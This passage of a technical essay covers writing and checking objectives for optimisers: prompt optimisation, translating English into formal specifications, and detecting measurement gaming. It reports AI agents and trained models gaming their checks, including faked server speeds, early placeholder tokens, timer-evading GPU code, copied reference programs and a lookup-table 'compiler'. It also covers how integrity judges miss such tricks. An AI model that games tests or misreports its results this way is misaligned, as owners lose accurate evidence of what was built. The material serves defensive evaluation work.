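DSPy, a programming framework from 2023, uses software to word prompts. The user states a task and supplies a metric, and an optimiser tries different prompts and keeps the one that scores best. *What Prompts Don't Say* tested one of DSPy's optimisers, COPRO, on prompts with 19 requirements for Llama 3.3. The first version used a vague metric: a language model rated from 1 to 10 how well each output followed the prompt. The second, COPRO-R, averaged the results of separate checks for all 20 requirements. A third method, a Bayesian search, used the same checks to decide which requirements to state. The table gives the percentage of requirements met.

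| Prompt | Explaining code | Travel advice | Product descriptions |
|--|--|--|--|
| Original | 75.4 | 80.3 | 83.5 |
| COPRO, overall rating | 80.4 | 78.5 | 86.8 |
| COPRO-R, separate checks | 84.2 | 81.1 | 91.3 |
| Bayesian search, separate checks | 77.3 | 81.0 | 92.2 |

The differences on travel advice are too small to mean much. Elsewhere, separate checks helped COPRO more than the overall rating did, and the Bayesian search made prompts roughly half as long. Separate checks also cost more per attempt. When the researchers let the version with the vague metric try 60 rounds of prompts instead of nine, at the same total cost as COPRO-R, it came within 0.2 points of COPRO-R on the code task but took 2.8 times as long.

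One optimised prompt for explaining code merged 19 instructions into 14 and raised the score from 75.4% to 86.7%, but it lost the instruction not to describe anything that isn't in the code. The loss is harmless if the model never invents parts of a program and the metric checks for this. Without that check, invented details don't lower the score, so the optimiser may drop the instruction even when the model needs it. DSPy users no longer have to find the right words for the model, but they still have to write the metric and make all the decisions described in earlier sections.

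### From English to formulas

A language model can also write the specification in one of the formal languages described earlier. Reported accuracy ranges from under half to nearly perfect, mostly because researchers set different tasks and count different things as correct.

Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, asked six models to translate 15 requirements from real documents, five times each. They checked the 450 formulas by hand and accepted any with the right meaning. GPT 5.2 was right on the first try 83% of the time, Gemini 3 Pro 81%, Claude Opus 4.5 75% and GPT 5-mini, the weakest, 63%. With 75 formulas per model, the gap between the top two is only one or two formulas. At least one of five attempts was right for 87–93% of requirements, but someone would have to identify the correct one.

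The most common errors were leaving out part of the requirement (32 cases) and defining a basic term badly (29). In 23 cases, the formula could be true even when the system broke the requirement. One requirement allowed an operator to override an automatic mode except under two special conditions. A typical translation was

$$G\big((\text{automatic}\wedge\neg\,\text{condition}_1\wedge\neg\,\text{condition}_2)\rightarrow X\,\text{override permitted}\big)$$

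where X means "at the next step". The formula guarantees permission when neither condition holds. When one does hold, the part before the arrow is false and the formula imposes nothing, so a system that always permits the override satisfies it. The exception, which was the point of the sentence, has disappeared. Only 17% of first attempts at this requirement were right, whereas every attempt succeeded on a longer one that spelled out what to repeat and when to stop.

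For contracts, the easiest test is whether a proof tool accepts the result. *From Informal to Formal* (Cao, Lu and colleagues, 2025) applied this test to ten open models in five languages, including Dafny, Lean and TLA+. The models were good at writing a piece of a proof from the code or detailed steps. However, a checker only establishes that a proof matches its formal statement, so a model could also pass by writing and proving an easier statement than the one intended.

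Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *VerusEval*, measured how much that matters. They collected 13,716 attempts to write contracts for Rust programs, together with the proofs, in a language called Verus. The models were GPT-4o and four open ones, all well behind the best of late 2026. Verus accepted about half the attempts. The researchers then compared each accepted contract, with precondition P and postcondition Q, with a reference contract (P₀, Q₀) by asking Verus to prove four implications:

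$$P_0\Rightarrow P,\qquad Q\Rightarrow Q_0,\qquad P\Rightarrow P_0,\qquad Q_0\Rightarrow Q$$

The first two together mean the contract is at least as strong as the reference, and the last two mean it is no stronger. Verus proved all four for 46.8% of the accepted contracts.

Only 104 of the 7,081 contracts were completely empty, meaning that they excluded every input or allowed every output. It is easier to write a contract that looks substantial but allows wrong answers. One program had to return the shortest list in a collection, but the model's contract only required a list of the right length, not one from the collection. Given the lists [1, 2] and [3], it would allow the answer [9]. A search service could satisfy a similar contract by returning ten invented pages.

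The 46.8% understates the models' success, because a failed proof doesn't show that two contracts differ. About 24% of the accepted contracts were definitely faulty, because they gave a wrong verdict on a test case or were proved empty. Another 42.3% passed every check, and the remaining third are uncertain. Wang and colleagues also reviewed 61 suspicious reference contracts and found likely defects in 36. When they repaired one, ten of the 11 contracts that had failed against it were equivalent to the repaired version.

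The table lists these results alongside two from Dafny, a programming language with built-in contracts. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 worked together on programs that came with tests. *AxDafny* (2026) describes a set of specifications that people wrote, with a model's help, for programming problems.

| Task | What counts as correct | Result |
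|--|--|--|
| English to temporal logic (Newcomb and Ochoa) | People judge that the meaning matches | 63–83% on the first try |
| Contracts and proofs in Verus (Wang and colleagues) | Verus accepts them and proves them equivalent to a reference | 46.8% of accepted contracts |
| Contracts and proofs for existing Dafny programs (*Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations*) | The program verifies and the tests pass | 98.2% of 110 programs within eight attempts |
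| Dafny specifications from problem statements (*AxDafny*) | A model's review finds no mismatch with the English | 14 of 250 flagged |

The 98.2% figure reflects newer models and repeated repairs, but also an easier task, since the program shows what it is supposed to do. One of the 14 specifications flagged in *AxDafny* represented a set of chosen objects as a list but did not forbid duplicates.

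Newer test sets check more than whether the file is valid. *TLA+-Bench* (2026) runs both a parser and a model checker on each specification, and *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) tries the specification on sample cases from programming contests and shows the model the failures. *SpecRL* (2026) trains models with a reward for specifications that reject wrong behaviour, so an empty specification, which rejects nothing, would earn no reward.

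### Checking a translation when the original is informal

No program can prove that a formula matches an English sentence, because the sentence has no exact meaning to compare it with. People can still look for cases where the two conflict.

One way to check a formula is to translate it back into English. Newcomb and Ochoa had each model explain how the parts of its formula matched the parts of the requirement, and found this helpful for hard cases. But a model that has just written a formula may describe the requirement instead of what the formula means. It is a better test to use a second model that is given only the formula. Newcomb and Ochoa also recommend ltl2timeline, a tool that avoids this problem by drawing a timeline from the formula alone.

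Another way is to show the owner an example on which two readings differ. Suppose the owner writes "the service may use stored results, except for news". One translation allows stored results for other queries but doesn't restrict them for news, while a second also forbids them for news. Software can search for a behaviour that the first formula permits and the second forbids, such as answering a query about today's election with last week's page. The owner can say that this is wrong without reading either formula. If the two formulas permit exactly the same behaviours, they are equivalent, but they may still share a mistake, as the identical wrong programs in the first section did.

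*DafnyCert* (2026) applies this idea to a single specification. It calls a specification weak if two programs both verify against it but return different outputs for the same valid input. The two programs and the input form a certificate that anyone can check with the ordinary Dafny tools, without trusting the software that found them. The weakness can be deliberate, as in the first section's specification that accepts any position where a value occurs in a list. Only the owner can therefore say whether the difference matters.

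The third check is a set of tests that somebody writes from the English without looking at the formula. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations*, tests exposed every defective specification, including some whose programs had passed verification. Wang and colleagues found tests less reliable. Their tests rejected 23.6% of the contracts that Verus had accepted, but of the contracts that passed the tests, Verus could prove only 63.2% equivalent to the reference.

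To find out what the tests missed, they took 395 contracts that were equivalent to their references and made 943 altered versions, each changed in a known way. The tests caught 391 of the 394 contracts that wrongly excluded valid inputs and 334 of the 415 whose guarantees were too weak, but none of the 72 whose guarantees were too strong. The tests' correct answers came from running a reference program, whose outputs happened to satisfy the extra guarantees. For example, if a program always returns the *first* position of a value, its outputs cannot show that a contract is wrong to require the first position when any would do. Someone who knows that any position is acceptable has to write a test for that.

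### A record of how the translation was made

Gordon and Matskevich (2023), in *Trustworthy Formal Natural Language Specifications*, object to learned translation altogether. People use proof assistants because they can inspect every step of a proof, but they can't inspect how a trained model gets from English to logic in the same way. Few methods leave a record that explains a surprising translation, and nobody can correct how the model interprets a single word. New software and new mathematics also bring new terms, for which there is little training data.

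Their alternative runs inside Lean, a proof assistant. A dictionary gives each word a grammatical role and a meaning, and a few rules combine neighbouring words. For "four is even", the dictionary defines "four" as the number 4, "even" as a property, and "is" as applying a property to a thing. The rules then produce even(4), along with a certificate showing how they used each word. With minor changes, the prototype correctly translated the descriptions selected from a textbook on verified programs.

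The certificate makes a misreading easy to find and fix, but somebody has to write the dictionary. If an entry defined "fast" as "within 200 ms", every sentence containing "fast" would get a flawless certificate, even though that may be the wrong meaning.

Arguably, the owner cares more about the result than how it was produced. An owner who rejects the election example has found a mistake, whether a model, a dictionary or a consultant wrote the formula. *DafnyCert* partly meets Gordon and Matskevich's own standard, because its evidence doesn't depend on trusting the tool that produced it. But confirmed examples cover only the cases somebody looked at, and a rejected example doesn't show which word was translated wrongly. Examples are probably good enough for a search service. If a mistake could kill someone, a team has reason to want both the examples and the trail showing how the formula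 was derived.

### Keeping the requirement in English

Some requirements may never need a formula. A language model can judge whether each output meets a written criterion such as "easy to skim", and the share that passes becomes the metric. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, one model drafted a plan or a short program for checking each requirement, and another applied the plan to every output. A person who reviewed 1,095 of these judgements agreed with 95.6% of them. The sample contained equal numbers of passes and failures where possible, so a grader that passed everything would have scored badly. The researchers had already revised the checks until the results agreed with human judgement.

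Graders do worse without that preparation, or when the fault is an omission. The untuned judge in LIFT, described earlier, passed more than half of the passages that people had failed. In *VerusEval*, a model gave the accepted contracts an average of 0.93 out of 1 for agreement with their programs, but Verus could prove fewer than half of the contracts equivalent to their references. Agreement is a looser standard than equivalence, because a contract can agree with a program and still omit most of what the program does. A team that saw only the average score would probably not expect so few proofs of equivalence.

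Grading every output also means calling a large model each time. Deng, Nie and Shieber (2026), in *Compile by Training*, use large models once, to turn a description into a small function that runs without them. Suppose the owner of the search service writes: "Decide whether a query needs fresh results or can use stored ones." The method then works as follows:

1. Large "teacher" models read the description and invent example queries, each with an answer.
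2. Software adds a small set of adjustable numbers, called an adapter, to a fixed language model with 0.6 billion parameters.
3. Training adjusts the adapter until the small model gives the teachers' answers.

The loss for the third step is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\sum_{(x,y)\in D}-\log p_\theta\big(y\mid r(x)\big)$$

where D is the set of examples, x a query, y the teacher's answer, r(x) the query inside a prompt based on the description, and θ the adapter. The formula is the same for every description. What the owner meant by "fresh" enters the loss only through the examples, so the teachers decide whether "weather in Paris" needs fresh results.

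Compiling took about 51 seconds on the fastest hardware tested. An earlier method, which predicts the adapter in one step, took 3.5 seconds. On a set of hard tasks, accuracy was 83.6% with training and 22.4% without. That gap overstates the new method's advantage, because the researchers had selected tasks on which the earlier one never matched the expected answer exactly. GPT-5.5 graded the answers and agreed with the researchers on 97.7% of 128 cases, though it was also one of the teachers.

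The choice of teachers mattered more than the number of examples. Replacing a third of the examples from a smaller teacher, GPT-5.4-mini, with examples from GPT-5.5 raised accuracy from 74.6% to 85.1%. In a separate test, using five times as many examples raised accuracy only from 82.1% to 86.6%.

Deng and colleagues warn that the function can inherit its teachers' errors. Updating the teachers later doesn't change a compiled function, so those errors remain. The function also avoids the drift that *What Prompts Don't Say* found after model updates. But an owner who disagrees with the answer for "weather in Paris" has to notice it, add the case to the description and compile again.

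## Checking that the finished objective still means what was asked

After an optimiser has worked on an objective, the owner has to check whether a good score still means a good system. It may not, because the objective may omit something people wanted, as when a limit on response time permits a blank page. Or the objective may be right, but the optimiser has exploited a flaw in how it is measured. Suppose the search service must return a correct page within 200 ms and logs its own response times. A design that writes the finishing time into the log before it starts work would report 0 ms for every query, however long users wait. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) counts both omitted and wrongly measured requirements as errors in a score.

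Omissions in the requirement and fooled measurements need different repairs. Rewording the requirement can rule out a useless blank page, but a fooled clock requires a better way to measure time. Earlier sections dealt mostly with omissions. Researchers who reward AI models for making programs faster have also repeatedly run into fooled measurements.

### Two hours to speed up a server

*InferenceBench* (2026) tested AI agents (language models that can run commands and edit files) on a job much like the one in the running example. Each agent received an open language model with 7 billion parameters, one H100 graphics processor (GPU), a script that reported its current score, and two hours to make the model answer requests as fast as possible. It had to leave a working server at the end. Fifteen agent configurations attempted each of four tasks three times, for a total of 180 runs.

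The table compares the best agent on each task with ordinary software that searches for good settings. Speedups are relative to a basic server written with PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library.

| Task | Speed metric | Basic server | Best agent | Best settings search |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| Long prompts | Time to the first token | 840 ms | 3.69× | 4.48× |
| Long answers | Time per token after the first | 41 ms | 12.03× | 15.23× |
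| Many users at once | Requests completed per second | 0.132 | 33.93× | 46.70× |
| A mixture | Geometric mean of all three, with times inverted | 1.68 | 3.66× | 5.69× |

A run had to pass two checks before its speed counted. The accuracy check used 500 multiple-choice questions, and the server had to get at least 95% as many right as the basic server did. For the integrity check, another AI agent checked the run's transcript, start-up script and logs for forbidden methods, such as returning prepared text or substituting a smaller model. A run that failed either check scored 1×, the same as no improvement.

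| Outcome | Runs |
|--|--|
| Passed both checks | 117 |
| Failed the accuracy check or did not complete it | 34 |
| Left no working server | 18 |
| Flagged for integrity | 11 |

The number of passing runs barely depended on the exact accuracy floor. Lowering the floor from 95% to 60% would have added none, and raising it to 97% would have removed one.

The researchers also checked the integrity judge by having a second model judge every run. The two agreed well, with a kappa of 0.82 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). People then examined 50 runs and found that the judge had wrongly flagged none and missed one violation. That miss is 2% of the audited runs but a larger share of the violations, since the judge flagged only 11 runs in total.

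### 118 million tokens per second

One agent, running GPT-5.3 Codex on the long-answers task, submitted a server that reported 118 million tokens per second and 6.4 nanoseconds per token. The best average any agent achieved on this task was 3.41 ms per token, about half a million times slower. An H100 can read roughly 20,000 bytes from its memory in 6.4 nanoseconds, which is far too little to cover the model's 7 billion parameters.

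The server nevertheless passed the accuracy check. The basic server had answered 128 of the 500 questions correctly, so the floor was

$$0.95\times 128=121.6$$

and the submitted server got 122 right. Without the integrity check, this run would have counted as a speedup of about 6.4 million, and the agent's average over three runs would have exceeded two million.

A score just above the floor is weak evidence of cheating, because quantization (storing the model's numbers less precisely) could also make a server that isn't cheating get six more answers wrong. The impossible speed is much stronger evidence. According to *InferenceBench*, the server returned text in the expected format without doing the full work of generating it. The accuracy check could not detect this because it used different requests. Those requests needed only the letter of a multiple-choice answer, while the speed test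 requested texts of up to 8,192 tokens that nobody marked. The share of all requests answered correctly and on time, recommended earlier, closes this gap because it measures accuracy and speed on the same answers.

The speed metric has a weakness of its own. For an answer of n tokens, it is

$$\text{time per token}=\frac{t_{\text{end}}-t_{\text{first}}}{n-1}$$

where the clock starts when the first token arrives. A server could write 8,000 tokens at normal speed, hold them all back, and send them in a burst lasting 51 microseconds. It would score 6.4 nanoseconds per token, although the user would wait as long as before.

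Two other runs made the first token arrive earlier instead of later. On the long-prompts task, their servers sent a single space as soon as a request arrived, before reading the prompt. The measured time to the first token fell below 3 ms, compared with about 240 ms for good servers that did not do this. The real model still wrote the answers, so no accuracy floor would have caught this. Timing the whole request would expose both the early space and the held-back burst, because neither makes the last token arrive sooner.

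### Why a plain search did better

Over all four tasks, the best search method reached a speedup of 11.53× in two hours, and even random search reached 10.20×. The best agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reached 8.08×. The agents knew of good options to try, since 96% of their transcripts mentioned quantization, one of the main ways to speed up a server, but the median run tried only one set of non-default settings. Some agents also found a fast configuration and then broke it. Scoring each run by the best valid server it measured at any point raises Claude Opus 4.6 from 3.89× to 7.77×. Telling Claude Opus 4.7 to change one setting at a time and keep the last 15 minutes for validation raised it from 2.25× to 8.61×. These models date from April 2026 or earlier, so current ones may well search better.

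The search software could only choose values for documented settings, such as how many requests to process together, so it had no way to send a fake first token. It could still reduce the model's precision too far, which the accuracy check was there to catch. Limiting the optimiser to a fixed list of settings is therefore safer, because it rules out most ways of gaming the timing measurement, but it also rules out any improvement that isn't on the list.

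More time did not reliably help the agents. When Claude Opus 4.5 had eight hours instead of two, its speedup fell from 3.37× to 3.24×, partly because more runs failed or broke the rules.

### Training models to write faster GPU code

The same thing happens when speed is a training reward. *CUDA-L1* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to rewrite 250 GPU programs and rewarded it for making them faster. In an early version, 82 of the 250 rewritten programs exploited the timer. A GPU can process several queues of work at once, but the timer measured only the main one. The programs moved their work to other queues, so the timer stopped before the work was finished. This produced an apparent overall speedup of 18× with no real improvement.

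Other programs made the problem smaller than specified, or returned a stored result when a new input occupied the same place in memory as an old one. Users of the published code found another trick, in which the program returned an empty placeholder and computed the answer only when the correctness check read it, after the timer had stopped.

Li and colleagues changed the timer to wait for every queue and made the test confirm that the output really existed. They also added defences against tricks they had not yet seen:

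- When the reward jumps, a second model examines the program, with the three most similar cases from a database of known tricks to help it.
- Training caps unusually high rewards, so that one spectacular result has limited influence.
- If a program appears more than three times as fast as the original, or more than twice as fast as the previous best, the software measures it again on another GPU. It accepts the result only if the two measurements differ by less than 10%.

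The last defence protects against random timing errors but not against a trick, which would work equally well on both GPUs. After these changes, Li and colleagues reported an average speedup of 3.12× and a median of 1.42×.

*Kevin* (Baronio, Marsella and colleagues, 2025) had more trouble with requirements missing from the reward. The models were supposed to write new GPU code to replace a reference program, but small ones often copied the reference. The copies were correct and properly timed, and nothing in the reward required new code. When a model cannot yet write a correct program of its own, a copy may be the only answer that gets any reward, so training reinforces copying. A larger model rewrote the easy steps and left the computationally heavy ones to PyTorch. The researchers then gave no reward to any answer that used PyTorch's ready-made operations.

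A program can trivially satisfy a rule that requires custom code. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) describes programs whose only custom step was to add zero to every number or multiply it by one.

### Visible and hidden scores

People found these tricks by looking at the programs or noticing an absurd number. A second score that the optimiser never receives can reveal less obvious cases. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, from a small file reader to an operating system. The agents could run visible tests that each checked one feature. Hidden tests checked the same features in combination. For a database, the visible tests covered joining tables and grouping rows separately, while a hidden test might require both in one query.

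Nearly every agent scored almost perfectly on the visible tests, but scores on the hidden tests varied widely. One database program passed all of the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones. It had a separate piece of code for each feature, and the pieces could not share information. Among the runs with the largest gaps between visible and hidden scores, the gap grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in task size, though size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

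The most extreme case was a C compiler, which should translate any C program into machine code. An agent ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored their outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" looked up each program in the table, and passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same search, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search software kept the table because it ranked candidates by visible score.

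Most of the programs with a gap were incomplete or badly designed rather than deliberate cheats, so a gap alone doesn't show cheating. A gap of zero isn't reassuring by itself either, since a compiler that fails every test also has a gap of zero.

The gap widened when the optimiser had more time. In an earlier experiment, Zhao and colleagues had agents speed up 43 GPU operations. The visible score was the speed of each operation in isolation, and the hidden score was the speed of training a whole model that contained the operation. After 10 steps, the share of tasks that had improved on the visible score was 26.4 percentage points higher than the share that had improved on the hidden score. After 100 steps, the difference was 57.8 points. The researchers suggest that agents find most of the real improvements early, so later steps increasingly select false ones.

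The figures count every visible gain without a hidden gain as reward hacking, which is too broad. If an operation takes 2% of the training time, making it twice as fast saves only 1% of the total, which measurement noise can hide. The figures therefore measure how often the visible score was misleading, which is what an owner needs to know, but not how often agents cheated.

There is also no typical point at which to stop. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a common pattern in which a score tracks quality at first, then stops doing so as optimisation produces outputs unlike those the scorer was built to judge. But Wahi notes that quality can also fall from the start, rise throughout, or fall and then recover. A score that is always ten points too high does no harm, because it still ranks every system correctly. The owner therefore has to watch how the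 two scores move, not only how far apart they are.

### Six checks

An owner can apply these checks in order, starting before the optimiser runs:

| Check | Sign of failure | Cost | What it misses |
|--|--|--|--|
| Score a system known to be useless | It scores nearly as well as a serious attempt, or passes tasks it did not do | A few lines of code | Tricks nobody has thought of |
| Keep a second measurement hidden | The visible score rises while the hidden one stalls or falls | Building and running another test | Faults that both measurements share |
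| Track qualities left out of the objective | One of them gets worse as the score improves | Little, if the system already records them | Qualities nobody records |
| Question results beyond physical limits | A result beats the calculated limit | Working out the limit for each task | False gains that stay within the limit |
| Read samples | A reader finds a method or an answer the owner would reject | People's time | Rare faults, and faults that look normal |
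| Revise the requirement or the measurement, then repeat the checks | The old trick still scores well | New runs, because old scores are no longer comparable | Tricks that the revision itself makes possible |

The owner should score **a useless system**, which is the laziest-system test from an earlier section. Published benchmarks have failed this test. τ-bench tests AI customer service agents mainly by comparing a database with its correct final state, and sometimes the agent should refuse a refund and leave the database unchanged. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail ones. In the same check on a newer benchmark, *MultiVerse* (2026), a do-nothing agent passed none of the 397 tasks. The owner should also score known cheats. For example, a server that sends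 a space immediately and then waits ten seconds should not get a good time.

**A hidden measurement.** Fresh inputs expose memorised answers, such as the compiler's table, but not manipulated timings. *InferenceBench* used new requests for the final score, but a fake first token works on new requests too. The hidden measurement has to use a different method to catch it. The owner of the search service could optimise against the server log and compare the result with timings from a sample of phones. This check can take more work than the original measurement. In *SpecBench*, each task had an average of 93 hidden tests and 59 visible ones. Like a set of test requests, the hidden measurement stops being independent evidence once the owner uses it to choose among designs.

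**Qualities outside the objective.** The most useful warning may come from a measure with no obvious connection to the goal. The model that Baronio and colleagues trained normally began its reasoning with "Okay" followed by a comma. During training, unusual openings such as "Okay Amigos" became more common from around step 48, about 15 steps before the model started to produce nonsense. For the search service, the owner might track total response time, the number of results per page and the share of people who immediately search again. Once one of these measures enters the objective, the optimiser can be rewarded for manipulating it, so the owner needs another.

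**Physical limits.** Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *SOL-ExecBench*, calculate the shortest possible running time for each of 235 GPU tasks:

$$T_{\min}=\max\left(\frac{\text{arithmetic operations}}{\text{operations per second}},\ \frac{\text{bytes moved}}{\text{bytes per second}}\right)$$

In one task, a program has to move 126 MB, which takes about 0.016 ms at 8 TB per second, but the arithmetic takes 0.06 ms, so the calculated minimum running time is 0.06 ms. A faster result prompts an audit of both the program and the calculation. The calculation can be wrong because it considers only the size of the data, and a legitimate program may be able to skip some of the work if the data contain many repeated values. The check also misses any trick that doesn't bring the time below the minimum, so Lin and colleagues use several other defences, which together flagged 14.5% of the submissions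 from their own agents.

Physics also limits how fast a search service can respond. Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre, so if a phone is 3,000 km from the server, a query and its reply need at least 30 ms. A reported time of 8 ms means the results came from somewhere nearer, such as the phone's own storage, or the clock is wrong.

About 6% of the runs in *InferenceBench* were flagged for integrity concerns. By the earlier calculation, a reviewer would need to read 48 runs at random for a 95% chance of seeing one. Starting with the highest scores is quicker, because successful tricks tend to score well. Reviewers need to see both the result and how the system got it, since the answers that followed a fake first token looked normal. *HealthAgentBench* (2026) has people and a language model review transcripts of trial runs before it accepts a task. If an agent finds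 a shortcut, or if several answers are reasonable, the task is redesigned.

A model can help with the reading, but it should not be the judge whose approval the system was optimised to win. In one case Wahi describes, a revised prompt raised a judge's approval rate for explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% by copying the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system was no more precise at identifying defects.

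When a check fails, the owner first has to decide which kind of failure it is. A C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under human supervision passed a standard suite of more than 900 programs, but it also wrongly accepted many invalid programs. The tests didn't reveal this because they contained only valid programs. This was an omission, and the repair is to add invalid programs to the tests. In *CUDA-L1*, the timer stopped too early, which was a measurement failure, and the repair was to make it wait for the work to finish.

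Asking the optimiser not to cheat takes less effort than either repair but is less reliable. *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026) added rules against cheating to every agent's instructions after seeing false speedups of more than 1,000×. Li and colleagues found that instructions were not enough to prevent the timing trick, and the agents in *InferenceBench* broke rules stated in their prompt. *CANN Bench* (2026) instead makes the defences part of the specification. For example, the submitted program must do the computation itself, and the evaluator must keep control of the clock.

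Stricter rules can also exclude good solutions. Lin and colleagues banned the use of several GPU queues, which prevents one way of hiding work but forbids a legitimate technique. More tests don't always help. When Zhao and colleagues added combined features to the visible tests, the gap for one database fell from 35 to 9 points, but the gap for the C compiler grew by 25 points.

Suppose the winning design for the search service draws an empty frame after 50 ms and the results after 600 ms, but the browser script stops timing at the frame. The requirement was for results, so the script needs to keep timing until they appear. The service's owner then has to time all the earlier designs again, because one that came last under the old timing may be the fastest.
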